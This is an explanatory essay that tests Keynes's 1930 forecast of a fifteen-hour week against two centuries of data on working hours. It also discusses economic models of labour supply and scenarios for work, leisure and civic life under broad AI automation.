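# What past productivity gains suggest about work, leisure and civic life after broad automation

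## The 1930 forecast of a fifteen-hour week and the futures now in dispute

In his short essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would live four to eight times as well as they did then and work about fifteen hours a week. Writers on work and technology still start from the essay because Keynes asked what people do with the gain when machines let them produce more in an hour, a question AI has led many people to ask again. Two centuries of records, on subjects from working hours to riots, provide evidence on this question. It is harder to judge how far that evidence applies to *broad automation*, in which machines can do most of the tasks that people now do for pay, at lower cost.

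Keynes's forecast began as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys, according to *The 15-Hour Week* (2021) by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Keynes reasoned that if a country's capital, its stock of machines and buildings, grew by 2 percent a year, it would be about seven and a half times larger after a century. He added that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 percent a year. His forecast that people would be four to eight times richer in a hundred years implies growth of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. The forecast was conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population. The predicted growth occurred even though neither condition was met.

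The fifteen hours rest on a separate argument, which people often misremember. Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because meeting them lifts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may have no limit, but he thought absolute needs do, and that once people had met them they would rather spend their energy on something other than getting richer. They would still want some work because of "the old Adam", his name for the habit of striving bred into people over countless generations, and three hours a day would be enough to satisfy it. As The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* points out, fifteen hours was therefore not his estimate of the labour that production would require. Some of his contemporaries did make estimates closer to that kind: the engineer Charles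 Steinmetz foresaw a two-hour day, and the technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, promised every North American family a sixteen-hour week.

Keynes wrote that once people no longer had to struggle for a living, they would face their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom and fill their leisure so as "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He dreaded this prospect and half expected a general "nervous breakdown". As evidence he pointed to the rich of his own day, whom he called an advance guard for everyone else. He judged that most of them had "failed disastrously" at the task. He worried less about technological unemployment, which he expected to be temporary. By this he meant job loss that comes when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it.

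The forecast of wealth came true early. Output per person in the United States in 2024 was 7.8 times its 1930 level, according to the independent writer Stella's *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (2026). Working hours have not fallen as far as forecast. The average week on American private payrolls was 34.4 hours in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which restates the official release. The think tank Avenir Suisse estimates that Swiss incomes are about six times as high as in 1930, while the average week is about 35 hours after holidays and absences, where a full-time worker once worked 47. Hours have fallen a long way since the nineteenth century, and even further over a whole lifetime because retirement is longer, but the working week is still nowhere near fifteen hours. Economists attribute this to new goods and rivalry between neighbours, among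 many other causes.

### Where a productivity gain can go

Hourly productivity is output divided by hours worked. If it doubles, someone on a forty-hour week can produce twice as much in the same forty hours, as much as before in twenty, or something in between. Keynes expected people to take a large part of the gain as free time.

Productivity gains can also reduce *home production*, the unpaid household work that includes cooking, cleaning, shopping and child care. A washing machine saves time on laundry, and a richer family can buy the dinner it used to cook. The family may keep the saved hours as free time, or one of its members may use them to take a job.

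All of this assumes that workers collect the gains from their own higher productivity. The owners of the machines may collect them instead, while other people lose pay or jobs. By Stella's figures, an hour of work in American business now yields two and a half times what it yielded in 1973, so sixteen hours produce what forty did. But an hour of ordinary pay (that of workers who are neither managers nor supervisors, measured against all prices except housing) buys only 19 percent more. An ordinary worker therefore needs thirty-four hours to buy what forty once bought, and could have taken the whole fifty-year gain as about six fewer hours of work a week. Stella estimates that owners took only about a fifth of the gap between sixteen and thirty-four hours. About two-fifths went to better-paid workers as wages spread apart, and she cannot cleanly separate the remainder. Her underlying paper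 is still under review, and the split depends on which prices one uses.

### The time budget

Crafts calculates how much time Keynes's fifteen-hour week would have left British men outside paid work. Eight hours of sleep a night leaves 112 waking hours a week. In 1931 men worked about 48 of those hours for pay, which left 64 for everything else, and a fifteen-hour week would have left 97.

*Market work* is work for pay or profit. *Home production* is unpaid work done in the household. *Leisure* is the time left after market work, home production, education and personal care, such as sleep and washing. Studies define these categories differently. Crafts counts as leisure all time not spent on sleep, market work or home production. The IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026) describes a count of working hours that includes unpaid farm work but excludes unpaid work at home.

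Between 1930 and 1970, American men aged 25 to 54 cut their market work from 44.7 to 40.1 hours a week, according to figures that Crafts cites. Over the same period their home production rose from 5.8 to 12 hours, largely because more wives had taken jobs, so their total work rose slightly.

Averages over people can mislead too. The economists Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez find that adults worldwide average 24.5 hours of market work a week and that 59 percent of them have jobs, according to *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. That comes to about 41 hours for each adult with a job. An average of fifteen hours per adult could mean that everyone works fifteen hours, or that three adults in eight work forty and the rest have no work.

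Economists say that higher hourly pay has two opposing effects on how long people work. The *income effect* reduces hours, because higher pay makes people richer, and richer people choose more free time along with more of everything else. The *substitution effect* increases hours, because people give up more pay for each hour they take off.

Keynes in effect expected the income effect to outweigh the substitution effect. But that comparison assumes that people's own wages are rising. People who live on dividends or a government grant become richer without giving up more pay for each hour off, so only the income effect applies. People whose wages fall because a machine does the same job become poorer, but they also give up less pay for each hour off. Broad automation could put large numbers of people in either position, which is one reason to be careful with evidence from two centuries of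 mostly rising wages.

### Why executives now predict short weeks

By late 2026 machines can read, write, see and make decisions well enough that Stella, a software developer who uses AI every day, finds it harder each year to name work that is safely beyond them. Amazon plans to spend over $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely data centres, and has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025. But American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, sees little evidence that AI has affected employment outside a few narrow sectors. People are asking Keynes's question more because of what they expect AI to do to work than because of any change yet visible in national employment figures.

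Several executives have predicted shorter working weeks. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, expects today's children to be working three and a half days a week in thirty years' time (Burleigh, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon predicts AI will cut the workweek*, 2026). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has suggested two or three days, and Eric Yuan of the video-call company Zoom three or four (Burleigh, *Zoom's CEO agrees with Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, and Jamie Dimon*). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos said in October 2026 that some people will find they can support a family on three days' work, that couples will be able to live on one income and that employers will struggle to hire (Fore, *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek …*, 2026). Elon Musk goes furthest, predicting that within ten to twenty years work will be optional, like growing vegetables that one could buy in a shop (Rogelberg, *Elon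 Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, 2025).

These forecasts rest on different mechanisms. Bezos describes the income effect, in which families choose to work less because they can afford to. He leaves out the substitution effect. If employers struggle to hire, they will raise wages, which will pull some of those people back to work. Gates expects machines to make people unnecessary for "most things" within ten years, so the short week becomes a way to share the remaining work. Musk's forecast requires somebody to pay everyone a "universal high income", and he has not explained how that would work. The economist Ioana Marinescu accepts full automation as the eventual outcome but doubts Musk's dates, because robots are costly and specialised.

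Dan Schawbel, who has studied four-day weeks for seven years and thinks well of them, expects none of this to happen by itself. In *AI will not give you Fridays off* (2026), he points out that Americans' average working week fell only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 now, despite electrification, the personal computer and the internet. He argues that firms used the gains to produce more, and that the computer extended work into evenings and weekends. Baker would answer that a country can choose to shorten its weeks and its working years. That is compatible with Schawbel's account, which describes what American firms do when left alone.

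### Six scenarios

The futures in dispute differ on whether paid work shrinks, whether people who stop working still receive an income, and what those people do all day. Several of these futures could occur at once, in different countries or among different age groups in the same country.

In the *shared-leisure scenario*, people work far less, have enough income and use their time well. Keynes hoped for it, and Bezos and Dimon predict something close to it. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) outlines a possible path to high productivity and high leisure by 2100. The scenario is likely only if hours fall across the population, rather than to zero for some people, and ordinary incomes hold up as hours fall. People who already have money without working would also have to be living well, a test Keynes thought the rich of 1930 had failed. It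 would help if people wanted that much free time. When Schawbel asked 3,000 employees in eight countries how many days they would work for the same pay, 34 percent chose four, 28 percent chose five and only 4 percent chose none.

Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, expects the *continued-work scenario*, in which people keep working much as they do now, on new tasks, for new wants or for status. He thinks people will be "much busier" than they supposed, will complain about it and will secretly be happy, as Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI …* (2026). Keynes's category of relative needs supplies a motive, since the desire to get ahead of the neighbours has no limit. If the scenario is right, hours should hold steady while productivity grows faster, and workers should fill the time AI saves them with more tasks. The scenario also requires someone to keep paying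 for human work when a machine costs less, and the past is a weak guide to whether they will. Stella argues that industrial machines were strong but could not see or judge, so each new one needed people to work beside it, and owners had to compete to hire them.

In the *passive-leisure scenario*, people spend most of their freed time on screens and other solitary entertainment. Spence (2026) warns in *The Future of Leisure* that online platforms capture free time unless something gives it structure, income and status. Keynes expressed a similar worry through the charwoman whose idea of heaven was to listen to the singing and take no part in it; he thought life would be tolerable only for those who sang. To support the scenario, time diaries, surveys in which people list everything they did on one day and how long it took, would have to show that people with enough money to do something else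 spend their extra free hours alone on screens. There would also need to be evidence that these people fare worse for it or wish they had spent the time differently, because otherwise the scenario is only an objection to other people's tastes.

In the *idleness scenario* people lose their work against their will, and with it their health, status and purpose. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicts heavy losses of white-collar jobs. The Mexican columnist Molano (2026), in *Las posibilidades económicas para los tataranietos de Keynes*, warns that more free time may bring no more happiness if AI displaces jobs and weakens the wage as the main income of households. Falling employment alone would not show that this scenario is happening, because people also leave work by choice. The harm would have to follow job loss itself, and some of it would have to remain after a pension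 or benefit replaced the pay. Some might remain because, as the economist Anton Korinek argues, most of the relationships that give people satisfaction now come from work.

None of the forecasters predicts the *civic-renewal scenario* outright, in which freed time flows into volunteering, associations and politics. Keynes comes nearest. He expected that when most people had escaped want, the nature of "one's duty to one's neighbour" would change, and that it would stay reasonable to strive on behalf of others after it had stopped being reasonable to strive for oneself. His forecast is about morals and doesn't mention clubs or elections, though he noted that the rich who failed at leisure were those with "no associations or duties or ties". Evidence that a fall in people's working hours had raised their *civic participation* (voting, volunteering, joining associations, attending meetings or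 worship) would support the scenario. Comparing busy people with idle people at one moment would not show this, because the two groups also differ in schooling, age and much else.

Dimon talks of shorter weeks, but he also gives a warning that fits the *dependence-and-unrest scenario*, in which people lose the bargaining power that work gave them and live on what others grant, leading to conflict or repression. He said that if AI automated a whole profession and put millions out of well-paid jobs at once, there would be "civil unrest", and that he would accept limits on layoffs, including at his own bank, to prevent it. His concern is the speed of the change, whereas Stella's account of income and taxes suggests a slower danger. The richest tenth of American households collects two-thirds of all income from ownership, while the government raises 68 cents of every tax dollar from pay for work.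 If wages shrink, the money for benefits shrinks too unless governments tax owners more, and people will no longer be able to press for that by withholding their labour. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist, also doubts that governments will easily find the political will for a basic income. Signs of this scenario would be protest, violence or sharp swings in voting where machines had displaced workers, and governments growing less generous to people whose work they no longer needed.

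## Statistics of hours worked since 1800

The average worker worldwide worked about 3,200 hours a year in 1800, or 60 to 65 hours a week with no holidays, and about 2,100 in 2025, or roughly 40 hours a week with two weeks off. These figures come from Andreescu and colleagues at the World Inequality Lab, who also estimate that hourly productivity rose about 24-fold over the same period. People took some of this gain as time off, but much less than Keynes predicted. All of the net fall in hours happened between 1860 and 1980.

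### Counting hours back to 1800

The series divides the world into 57 territories, made up of 48 countries and nine groupings for everywhere else. It counts "economic labour", meaning any work that produces something included in national accounts. This covers market work, unpaid family labour on farms, and forced labour, including slavery, but not home production.

For the years since 1960, the economists could mostly use individual answers to employment and time-use surveys. For earlier years they relied on surveys of industry, mostly of factories. Historians had already compiled many of these surveys, which often give only weekly or daily hours. To get annual totals, the economists assumed that the working week shortened gradually from six days to five during the twentieth century and that paid holidays increased slowly.

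In his widely used nineteenth-century data, Angus Maddison assumed that workers in every country worked British hours, which were unusually short. Michael Huberman set out to correct this in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, using a survey of firms that the US Department of Labor published in 1900. Huberman and Minns (2005) extended the figures to 2000 for 14 countries in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*. Some of their estimates of annual hours per worker are below.

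| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,853 | 1,878 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,696 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,696 | 1,443 |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,758 | 1,653 |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 2,023 | 1,815 | 1,797 |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,783 | 1,627 |

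The early figures cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 on are total hours divided by all workers, including part-timers. Huberman and Minns compared the two methods for Denmark and found that they differed by only 17 hours a year in 1950 but by 161 in 2000. Some of the later fall in hours therefore reflects more part-time jobs rather than a shorter week for full-time workers. Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) continues the same series to 2023 and has a similar change in method.

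### How much of the gain went to shorter hours

Output per person rose about 15-fold between 1800 and 2025, from roughly €900 a year to €14,000 (in 2025 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living). If people had kept working the hours of 1800, it would have risen 24-fold, as hourly productivity did. By working less, they gave up somewhat more than a third of that potential output, which Andreescu and colleagues describe as using 35 to 40 percent of the productivity gain for leisure. Their definition of leisure covers all time outside economic labour, including housework, school and retirement.

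The 36 percent figure is calculated correctly, but it can't show how strongly hours respond to productivity. The average person, counting children and the old, now works about 500 hours a year less than in 1800. At today's €16 an hour, those hours would produce another €8,000 on top of the current €14,000, and €8,000 is 36 percent of €22,000. Because the calculation values every hour given up since 1800 at today's productivity, the result is just the percentage by which hours fell. The same fall in hours would give 36 percent even if productivity had only doubled or hadn't grown at all.

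Growth compounds, so dividing productivity gains between higher output and shorter hours requires growth rates. Hourly productivity grew about 1.4 percent a year for 225 years, while output per person grew about 1.2 percent a year and hours per person fell about 0.2 percent a year. About 15 percent of the productivity growth went to shorter hours (0.47 out of 3.18, using natural logarithms of the multiples), and the other 85 percent went to higher output.

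This 15 percent is the *elasticity* of hours, the percentage change in hours that goes with a one percent rise in productivity. Andreescu and colleagues estimate it by regressing hours on productivity across all territories and years. They get -0.13 when they compare all territories with each other and -0.18 when they compare each territory only with its own past, and they prefer the round number -0.15. At that elasticity, doubling productivity cuts hours by 10 percent, from a 40-hour week to a 36-hour week.

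The regression has 12,882 observations, one for each territory in each of 226 years. Nobody surveyed hours that often in the nineteenth century, so many of these values must be estimates that fill gaps, and the result is less precise than the tiny reported statistical error suggests. Errors in hours also bias the result, because hourly productivity is output divided by hours. Overstating hours therefore understates productivity and exaggerates the negative link between them. This bias is probably small, because productivity varied far more than any plausible error in hours.

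In about 21,000 records of wages and weekly hours from 1870 to 1900, most of them American, Huberman and Minns found that a 10 percent higher wage went with a working week about 1 percent, or about 35 minutes, shorter. For 1970 to 2000, they found a response roughly half as large in construction, manufacturing and mining, and almost none when they included all industries.

At an elasticity of -0.15, productivity would have to rise more than 900-fold before someone who now works 2,100 hours a year worked only 750, or Keynes's fifteen hours a week for fifty weeks. At -0.18, it would have to rise 300-fold. Keynes's forecast implies an elasticity of about -0.4 if the starting point is the 48-hour week that British men worked in 1931.

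### When hours fell

World hours worked per person rose by 4 percent between 1800 and 1860, fell by 41 percent between 1860 and 1980, and have risen by 8 percent since.

Hours had been rising in Europe before 1800. Hans-Joachim Voth and other historians have documented longer hours in European manufacturing between the 1770s and the 1840s. Weeks of 60 hours or more became normal, and people worked more days in the year as customs such as "Saint Monday", an unofficial Monday off, died out. The historian Jan de Vries suggested that households chose to work more so that they could buy new consumer goods. Andreescu and colleagues think this may be true of some trades, but that the main cause was employers' power to impose long hours on unorganised workers. They note that wages were very low and that average height in Britain fell over the same decades, which is hard to reconcile with people working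 longer to live better. If they are right, the first machines to raise productivity on a large scale lengthened the working year for the people who worked with them.

Between 1860 and 1980, hours worked fell 41 percent while world productivity rose six- or sevenfold, by the growth rates that Andreescu and colleagues report. This implies an elasticity of hours with respect to productivity close to -0.3, twice the two-century average. Keynes made his forecast in the middle of the fastest decline in hours on record, and this elasticity is not so far from what the forecast required.

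Hours fell unevenly within this period. In the 14 countries Huberman and Minns covered, average annual hours dropped by 520 between 1913 and 1929, a third of the decline from 1870 to 2000. At an elasticity of -0.15, productivity would have to quadruple to cause a drop that large. In Europe and North America, productivity grew by perhaps 30 or 40 percent in those sixteen years. Part of the drop may be an artifact of the data, because the 1913 figures come from Huberman's work and the 1929 figures from International Labour Organization (ILO) reports. But other evidence also indicates that the workday got much shorter around then. Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020) cites the economist Dora Costa, who found that the typical American worked ten hours a day in the 1880s and eight by 1920, six days a week in both periods.

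Since 1980 world productivity has more than doubled while hours per person have risen, partly because more women have taken jobs. Hours per worker have kept falling, but slowly, with an elasticity of only about -0.08 since 1980. Trends have also differed widely between countries. German hours went on falling steeply while American hours levelled off, South Korean hours rose until the 1980s and then fell, and Chinese hours rose during the 1990s and early 2000s.

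Andreescu and colleagues offer two explanations for the slowdown. Unions and socialist parties lost strength after 1980, and an extra hour off may be worth less to someone who works 40 hours a week than to someone who works 60. They note that recent trends are hard to reconcile with the second explanation, because hours have fallen more in rich Europe than in poorer regions where people work longer. If free time lost value as people gained more of it, one would expect hours to fall more in the poorer regions.

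### Fewer hours or fewer workers

Average hours have fallen since 1800 almost entirely because each worker works less. About 60 to 65 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worked in 1800, and about the same share works now. Hours per person of working age therefore fell from about 2,100 to 1,300 a year, nearly the same proportion as hours per worker.

Although the total held steady, who did the work changed considerably. About 80 to 85 percent of working-age men had work until the 1960s or 1970s, and about 75 percent do now, mostly because young men stay in education longer. Women's employment was high in farming societies, fell as factories and the male breadwinner became the norm, and rose again with service jobs in the later twentieth century.

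Writing for the IMF in 2026, Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez go much further and argue from this reshuffling that economic development does not shorten the work of adults aged 20 to 59. In the United States, these adults averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900, counting people without jobs, and still do today, because men's hours fell as much as women's rose. Teenagers and people over 60 do work less in richer countries, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and public pensions, since income does not predict hours at those ages after accounting for both.

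This apparent conflict with a 38 percent fall comes mostly from differences in the periods and ages covered. Andreescu and colleagues start in 1800 and include the ages at which school and retirement have cut hours most. Gethin and Saez rely mainly on surveys from recent decades, a period in which Andreescu and colleagues also find no fall in hours per person. The American figure for 1900 is harder to reconcile. It depends on how well old censuses recorded women's unpaid work on farms, and if they missed much of it, the true average was higher than 30 hours. Even so, the American record suggests that adults in the middle of life, taken together, gained little or no time off from market work over the twentieth century. Men gained some, while many women swapped unpaid work at home for a job.

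### The United States and Europe at equal productivity

An hour of work produces about the same amount, €55 to €60, in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden. But output per person is 20 to 30 percent higher in the United States, and Andreescu and colleagues attribute all of that gap to longer American hours. In 2000 the average American worked 28 percent more hours a year than the average German and 30 percent more than the average French worker. Holidays explain much of the difference. Huberman and Minns estimate that Germans' extra days off account for 45 percent of the gap in hours between Germany and the United States.

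Europeans worked longer years than Americans until about the 1970s, and economists often date the gap in working hours to that decade. Huberman and Minns show that the difference in behaviour is much older. From 1870 on, hours fell by 0.53 percent a year in Europe, against 0.36 percent in the United States, Canada and Australia. Europeans already had more than twice as many days off in 1900. When the United States reached an output of $5,000 per person in 1910, its working year was 30 percent longer than France's was when France reached the same output in 1950.

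### Rising income or organised workers

The usual economic explanation for the long fall in hours is that the income effect outweighed the substitution effect, as Keynes assumed. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2017) gives this some support. It finds that adults in poor countries today work substantially more hours than adults in rich ones, among both men and women and at every age and level of education. *Global Working Hours* (Gethin and Saez, 2025), which covers 160 countries, finds a weaker pattern, with hours lowest in poor and rich countries and highest in between.

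The income explanation in its simplest form can't account for the difference in hours between the United States and Europe, because countries with equal productivity don't work about equally long. The economist Edward Prescott defended the explanation by pointing to taxes. He argued that Europeans keep less of what they earn in an extra hour, so they have less reason to work it. But European hours began to fall long before modern taxes existed. Gethin and Saez do find that higher taxes on labour go with shorter hours, both between countries and within them over time, but the link disappears once they control for working-time rules and the size of the formal sector. That result isn't decisive, because countries with high taxes mostly have strict rules too, which makes the two hard to separate statistically.

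Andreescu and colleagues prefer a political explanation. They argue that workers do not choose their hours freely, that employers want long ones, and that hours fell when workers gained the power to insist on it through unions, labour parties and the vote. They therefore call their estimate a "political" elasticity. The timing fits well. Hours rose when workers had no organisation, fell during the century or so when the labour movement was strong, and fell fastest around the end of the First World War, when European countries widened the suffrage, union membership grew and the newly founded ILO promoted the eight-hour day. The geography fits too, since Europe was the home of the labour movement and Europeans cut their hours most. Unlike the simple income explanation, the political one also accounts for workers who want a shorter week but are unwilling to fall behind neighbours who keep working.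 A rule that binds everybody removes that worry.

The explanation that unions and politics shortened working hours has weak points. Huberman and Minns found no significant effect of union membership on hours before 1913, when few workers belonged to unions. They did find shorter weeks where more people voted, and they calculate that the Dutch week would have been two hours shorter with France's turnout, but the result is statistically weak. The difference in hours between Americans and Europeans at equal incomes is older than strong unions and the welfare state. The hours of self-employed people have also moved in the same direction as those of employees. Andreescu and colleagues read this as a sign that social norms matter, but it fits the income explanation at least as well, because self-employed people can decide to work less without bargaining with an employer.

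Huberman and Minns offer a third explanation for why Americans work longer hours than Europeans. Land was plentiful in the New World and people lived close to their work, so the short journey made it easier to work more days. Across the countries they study, land per person in 1870 correlates strongly with annual hours in 2000 (0.68). Among the European countries alone the correlation is only 0.12, so most of the overall correlation reflects the difference between Europe and the United States, Canada and Australia. Geography also can't explain why Australians, who had just as much room as Canadians, worked about 700 fewer hours a year in 1900. Australia was the first country to legislate for the eight-hour day on a broad scale.

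The most plausible explanation combines income and politics. Rising productivity made shorter hours affordable and probably made people want them, while labour organisation and law decided when hours fell and by how much. We cannot tell from the record how much each contributed, because high incomes, strong unions and strict rules tended to occur together. The economists behind the long series also have a stake in the political explanation. All four contributed to *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026), which proposes cutting the average working year from about 2,100 hours to about 1,000 by 2100. This is a reason to separate their data from the interpretation, but not to doubt the data.

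### Limits of the record

The series is weakest at its start. About 68 percent of the world's workers were in farming in 1800, and more than half still were in 1950, yet the data on hours before 1960 come mostly from factories. Andreescu and colleagues checked that hours in and out of manufacturing have moved together since 1960 and usually differ by no more than one or two hours a week, but they cannot run the same check for 1800. If farmers in 1800 worked fewer hours a year than factory workers, the true fall is smaller than 34 percent. In Europe, at least, part of the fall after 1860 only reversed the rise of the previous hundred years.

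Historical statistics of hours worked leave out home production. Time-use surveys comparable with today's began only in the 1960s, so there is no way to know how many hours people in 1850 spent cooking, hauling water or minding children. The gap is large, since people today do roughly as many hours of domestic labour as economic labour. Only time diaries can show how much of the fall in working hours became leisure.

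Machines have also never replaced most human labour. The closest case is farming, whose share of the world's jobs fell from 68 to 23 percent, but the people who left the land, or their children, found other work. The employment rate did not change, and the elasticity describes how people with jobs and mostly rising wages divided the gain between income and leisure.

Broad automation would change what the numbers mean. If a few people ran machines that made almost everything, output per hour worked would be enormous. An elasticity of -0.15 would then imply shorter weeks for those few people, but it would not show whether anyone else had an income. The political explanation would apply no better, because workers won shorter hours partly through strikes, and a strike would cost an employer very little if machines could do the work more cheaply.

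## Economic models of why people work less as they grow richer

Economists usually explain the long fall in hours with a model of one person choosing between money and free time. In that model, the elasticity of about -0.15 in the historical record is what remains after two larger effects partly cancel. Broad automation could change one effect without the other, so it helps to understand each separately.

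### One worker's choice of hours

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, works 40 hours a week and has no other income, so she spends $800 a week. If her wage doubles to $40, she could earn the same $800 in 20 hours or $1,600 in 40. Working any number of hours between 20 and 40 would give her both more money and more free time than before.

To separate the two effects, economists imagine doubling a worker's wage from $20 to $40 an hour and taking $800 a week away from her. She can still afford her old life by working her old 40 hours, but an hour off now costs her $40 instead of $20. With the tastes described below, she goes up to about 46 hours, and the six extra hours are the substitution effect. When she gets the $800 back, her wage stays at $40 but she is richer, so she cuts her week to 36 hours. That ten-hour cut is the income effect. Overall, she works four hours less than at the start,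 a fall of 10 percent, and her weekly income rises by 80 percent to $1,440.

The numbers come from a common utility function, a formula for how satisfied she is with each combination of consumption and work:

u = c^(1−σ) / (1−σ) − ψ · h^(1+1/θ) / (1+1/θ)

Here c is consumption, h is hours, and ψ sets how much she dislikes work in general. The number σ sets how quickly another dollar loses value as she gets richer, and θ sets how readily she changes her hours when an hour pays more but she is no richer. She works until the value of what another hour would buy equals the burden of working it. For someone who lives on wages alone, hours are then proportional to the wage raised to the power −(σ−1)/(σ+1/θ). If σ is 1, the two effects cancel and hours don't change with the wage. Hours fall as the wage rises only if σ is above 1, so that doubling her consumption more than halves the value of another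 dollar.

The example uses a σ of about 1.53 and a θ of 0.5, which give an elasticity of -0.15. Other pairs give the same elasticity. With a θ of 0.25 and a higher σ, her hours would rise only to 44 before falling to the same 36. The historical record gives a much better estimate of the net result than of the two effects.

### A formula for slowly falling hours

For about thirty years most macroeconomic models assumed that the two effects cancel, because American hours per person of working age showed no overall trend after 1950. Boppart and Krusell (2016) argue in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* that the postwar United States is an exception. Across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, hours per person fell by 0.46 percent a year on average. American hours per worker outside farming fell by about 0.3 percent a year between 1830 and 2015.

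They look for tastes that would make people cut their hours at a constant rate for as long as productivity grows at a constant rate, and they prove that such tastes must take this form:

u(c, h) = [ (c · v(h · c^(ν/(1−ν))))^(1−σ) − 1 ] / (1−σ)

The function v falls as the quantity in its brackets rises, which makes work a burden. If ν is zero, that quantity is hours, and the formula becomes the standard one, which predicts constant hours. If ν is above zero, the same forty hours are a greater burden to someone who consumes more, which strengthens the income effect.

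When productivity grows by a factor γ, hours change by a factor γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν). The quantity inside v stays the same because it changes by a factor of γ^(−ν) × γ^ν = 1. The worker is as content with her shorter week at the new income as she was with her longer week at the old one, and the same step can repeat indefinitely.

Boppart and Krusell estimate ν from rough averages. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year and hours fall by 0.4 percent, then 0.996 = 1.02^(−ν), which gives a ν of about 0.2. Since ν is the elasticity of hours with its sign reversed, it can be compared with the 0.15 from the long world series, which is slightly smaller. Hours that fall by 0.4 percent a year take about 175 years to halve. In a VoxEU article, the two economists forecast that a 40-hour week will shrink to 33 hours in fifty years if productivity keeps growing as it has.

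The formula summarises the average well, but Boppart and Krusell chose it to fit a steady decline, so its fit does not show that the decline will continue. Hours per person rose in the first half of the nineteenth century, fell quickly until about 1980 and have risen slightly since. No constant ν can produce that pattern. For the American case, Boppart and Krusell point to tax cuts under President Reagan, women's entry into paid work, stagnant wages for most workers and the baby boomers reaching working age. They assume that labour laws and other institutions follow people's tastes in the long run. Economists who give unions and politics a larger role reject that assumption, and the formula cannot settle the dispute. It also describes how long workers work and explains little about whether people have jobs.

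Most studies that look directly for the income effect find it, though it is often small. *The Leisure Gains from International Trade* (2024) treats the opening of trade as a source of extra income and attributes 7 percent of the fall in hours per worker between 1950 and 2014 in high-income countries to trade.

### Hours in poor and rich countries

If the income effect is stronger, people in poor countries should work longer than people in rich ones. Bick and colleagues compared working hours in 48 countries using household surveys that measured hours in the same way. Adults, including those without jobs, worked an average of 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 18.9 in the richest third. The average for the middle third was 21.7, according to the American Economic Association. The elasticity of hours per adult with respect to output per hour was -0.15, the same as in the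 historical series.

The match is less exact than it looks because about three-quarters of the gap in hours worked per adult between poor and rich countries comes from the share of adults who work, and only a quarter from the length of their week. The models describe hours per worker, for which the elasticity is -0.12.

Bick and colleagues also found that, across all the countries together, a worker whose wage was 10 percent higher worked about 0.9 percent fewer hours. When they accounted for both the worker's own wage and the country's productivity, only the wage was still related to hours. This suggests that people in poor countries work long hours mainly because their own pay is low, as the income effect implies.

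Within the richest countries, however, people on higher wages work the same hours as others or longer ones, whereas a formula with one ν for everybody predicts that they work less. Boppart and Krusell suggest several possible explanations. People may work more while their wage is temporarily high, some jobs pay more per hour for longer hours, and people who find effort easy may both earn more and work more. They also cite a study of American households that found a negative link between wages and hours, with an implied ν of 0.184. The evidence on individuals is too mixed to confirm or refute the theory.

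Rich countries tax work more heavily, which complicates comparisons between countries. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos built a model that matches taxes, government transfers and hours across countries, and concluded that income effects explain most of the difference in hours. Gethin and Saez, however, find in *Global Working Hours* that accounting for transfers removes only part of the link between labour taxes and hours, so income and substitution effects cannot fully explain the differences. They give regulation a large role. A model that includes only income and taxes as causes will attribute any effect of regulation to one of them, which is a reason to discount the first paper's result somewhat.

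### New wants, rivalry and unequal pay

Keynes thought that the value of extra income would fall quickly once people had met their absolute needs. New goods slow that fall, because they give people something else to buy. Freeman, in *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?*, lists home computers, the internet, cheap flights and central heating among the things Keynes's generation lacked. He adds that poorly paid people must work long hours to afford what has become normal, along with rent and a reserve for emergencies. His explanation is plausible, but he does not measure how many hours of work new goods account for.

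Rivalry between neighbours would keep hours constant as wages rise if people cared only about how their consumption compares with the average. If everybody's wage doubles and hours stay the same, each person consumes twice as much but keeps the same position relative to the average. An hour of work earns twice as many dollars, but each dollar buys half as much of a lead over the average, so the value of an hour's work is unchanged and people have no reason to change their hours. Under this model, the working week would have stayed at its 1870 length. Hours have fallen a long way since then, so rivalry can be only part of what drives people, but the larger that part is, the closer the elasticity of hours with respect to wages is to zero.

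Freeman's main answer is that Keynes and most economists of his time underestimated the substitution effect. He argues that in recent decades it has become at least as strong as the income effect, especially in the United States, and that unequal pay has strengthened it. Where a promotion brings a large pay rise, working an extra hour improves the chance of promotion as well as earning an hour's pay. Bonuses and commissions have a similar effect. As evidence, he notes that people work longer hours in advanced countries with more inequality and, within the United States, in occupations with more unequal pay. These are correlations, and may partly reflect ambitious people choosing occupations where the top earners are paid much more.

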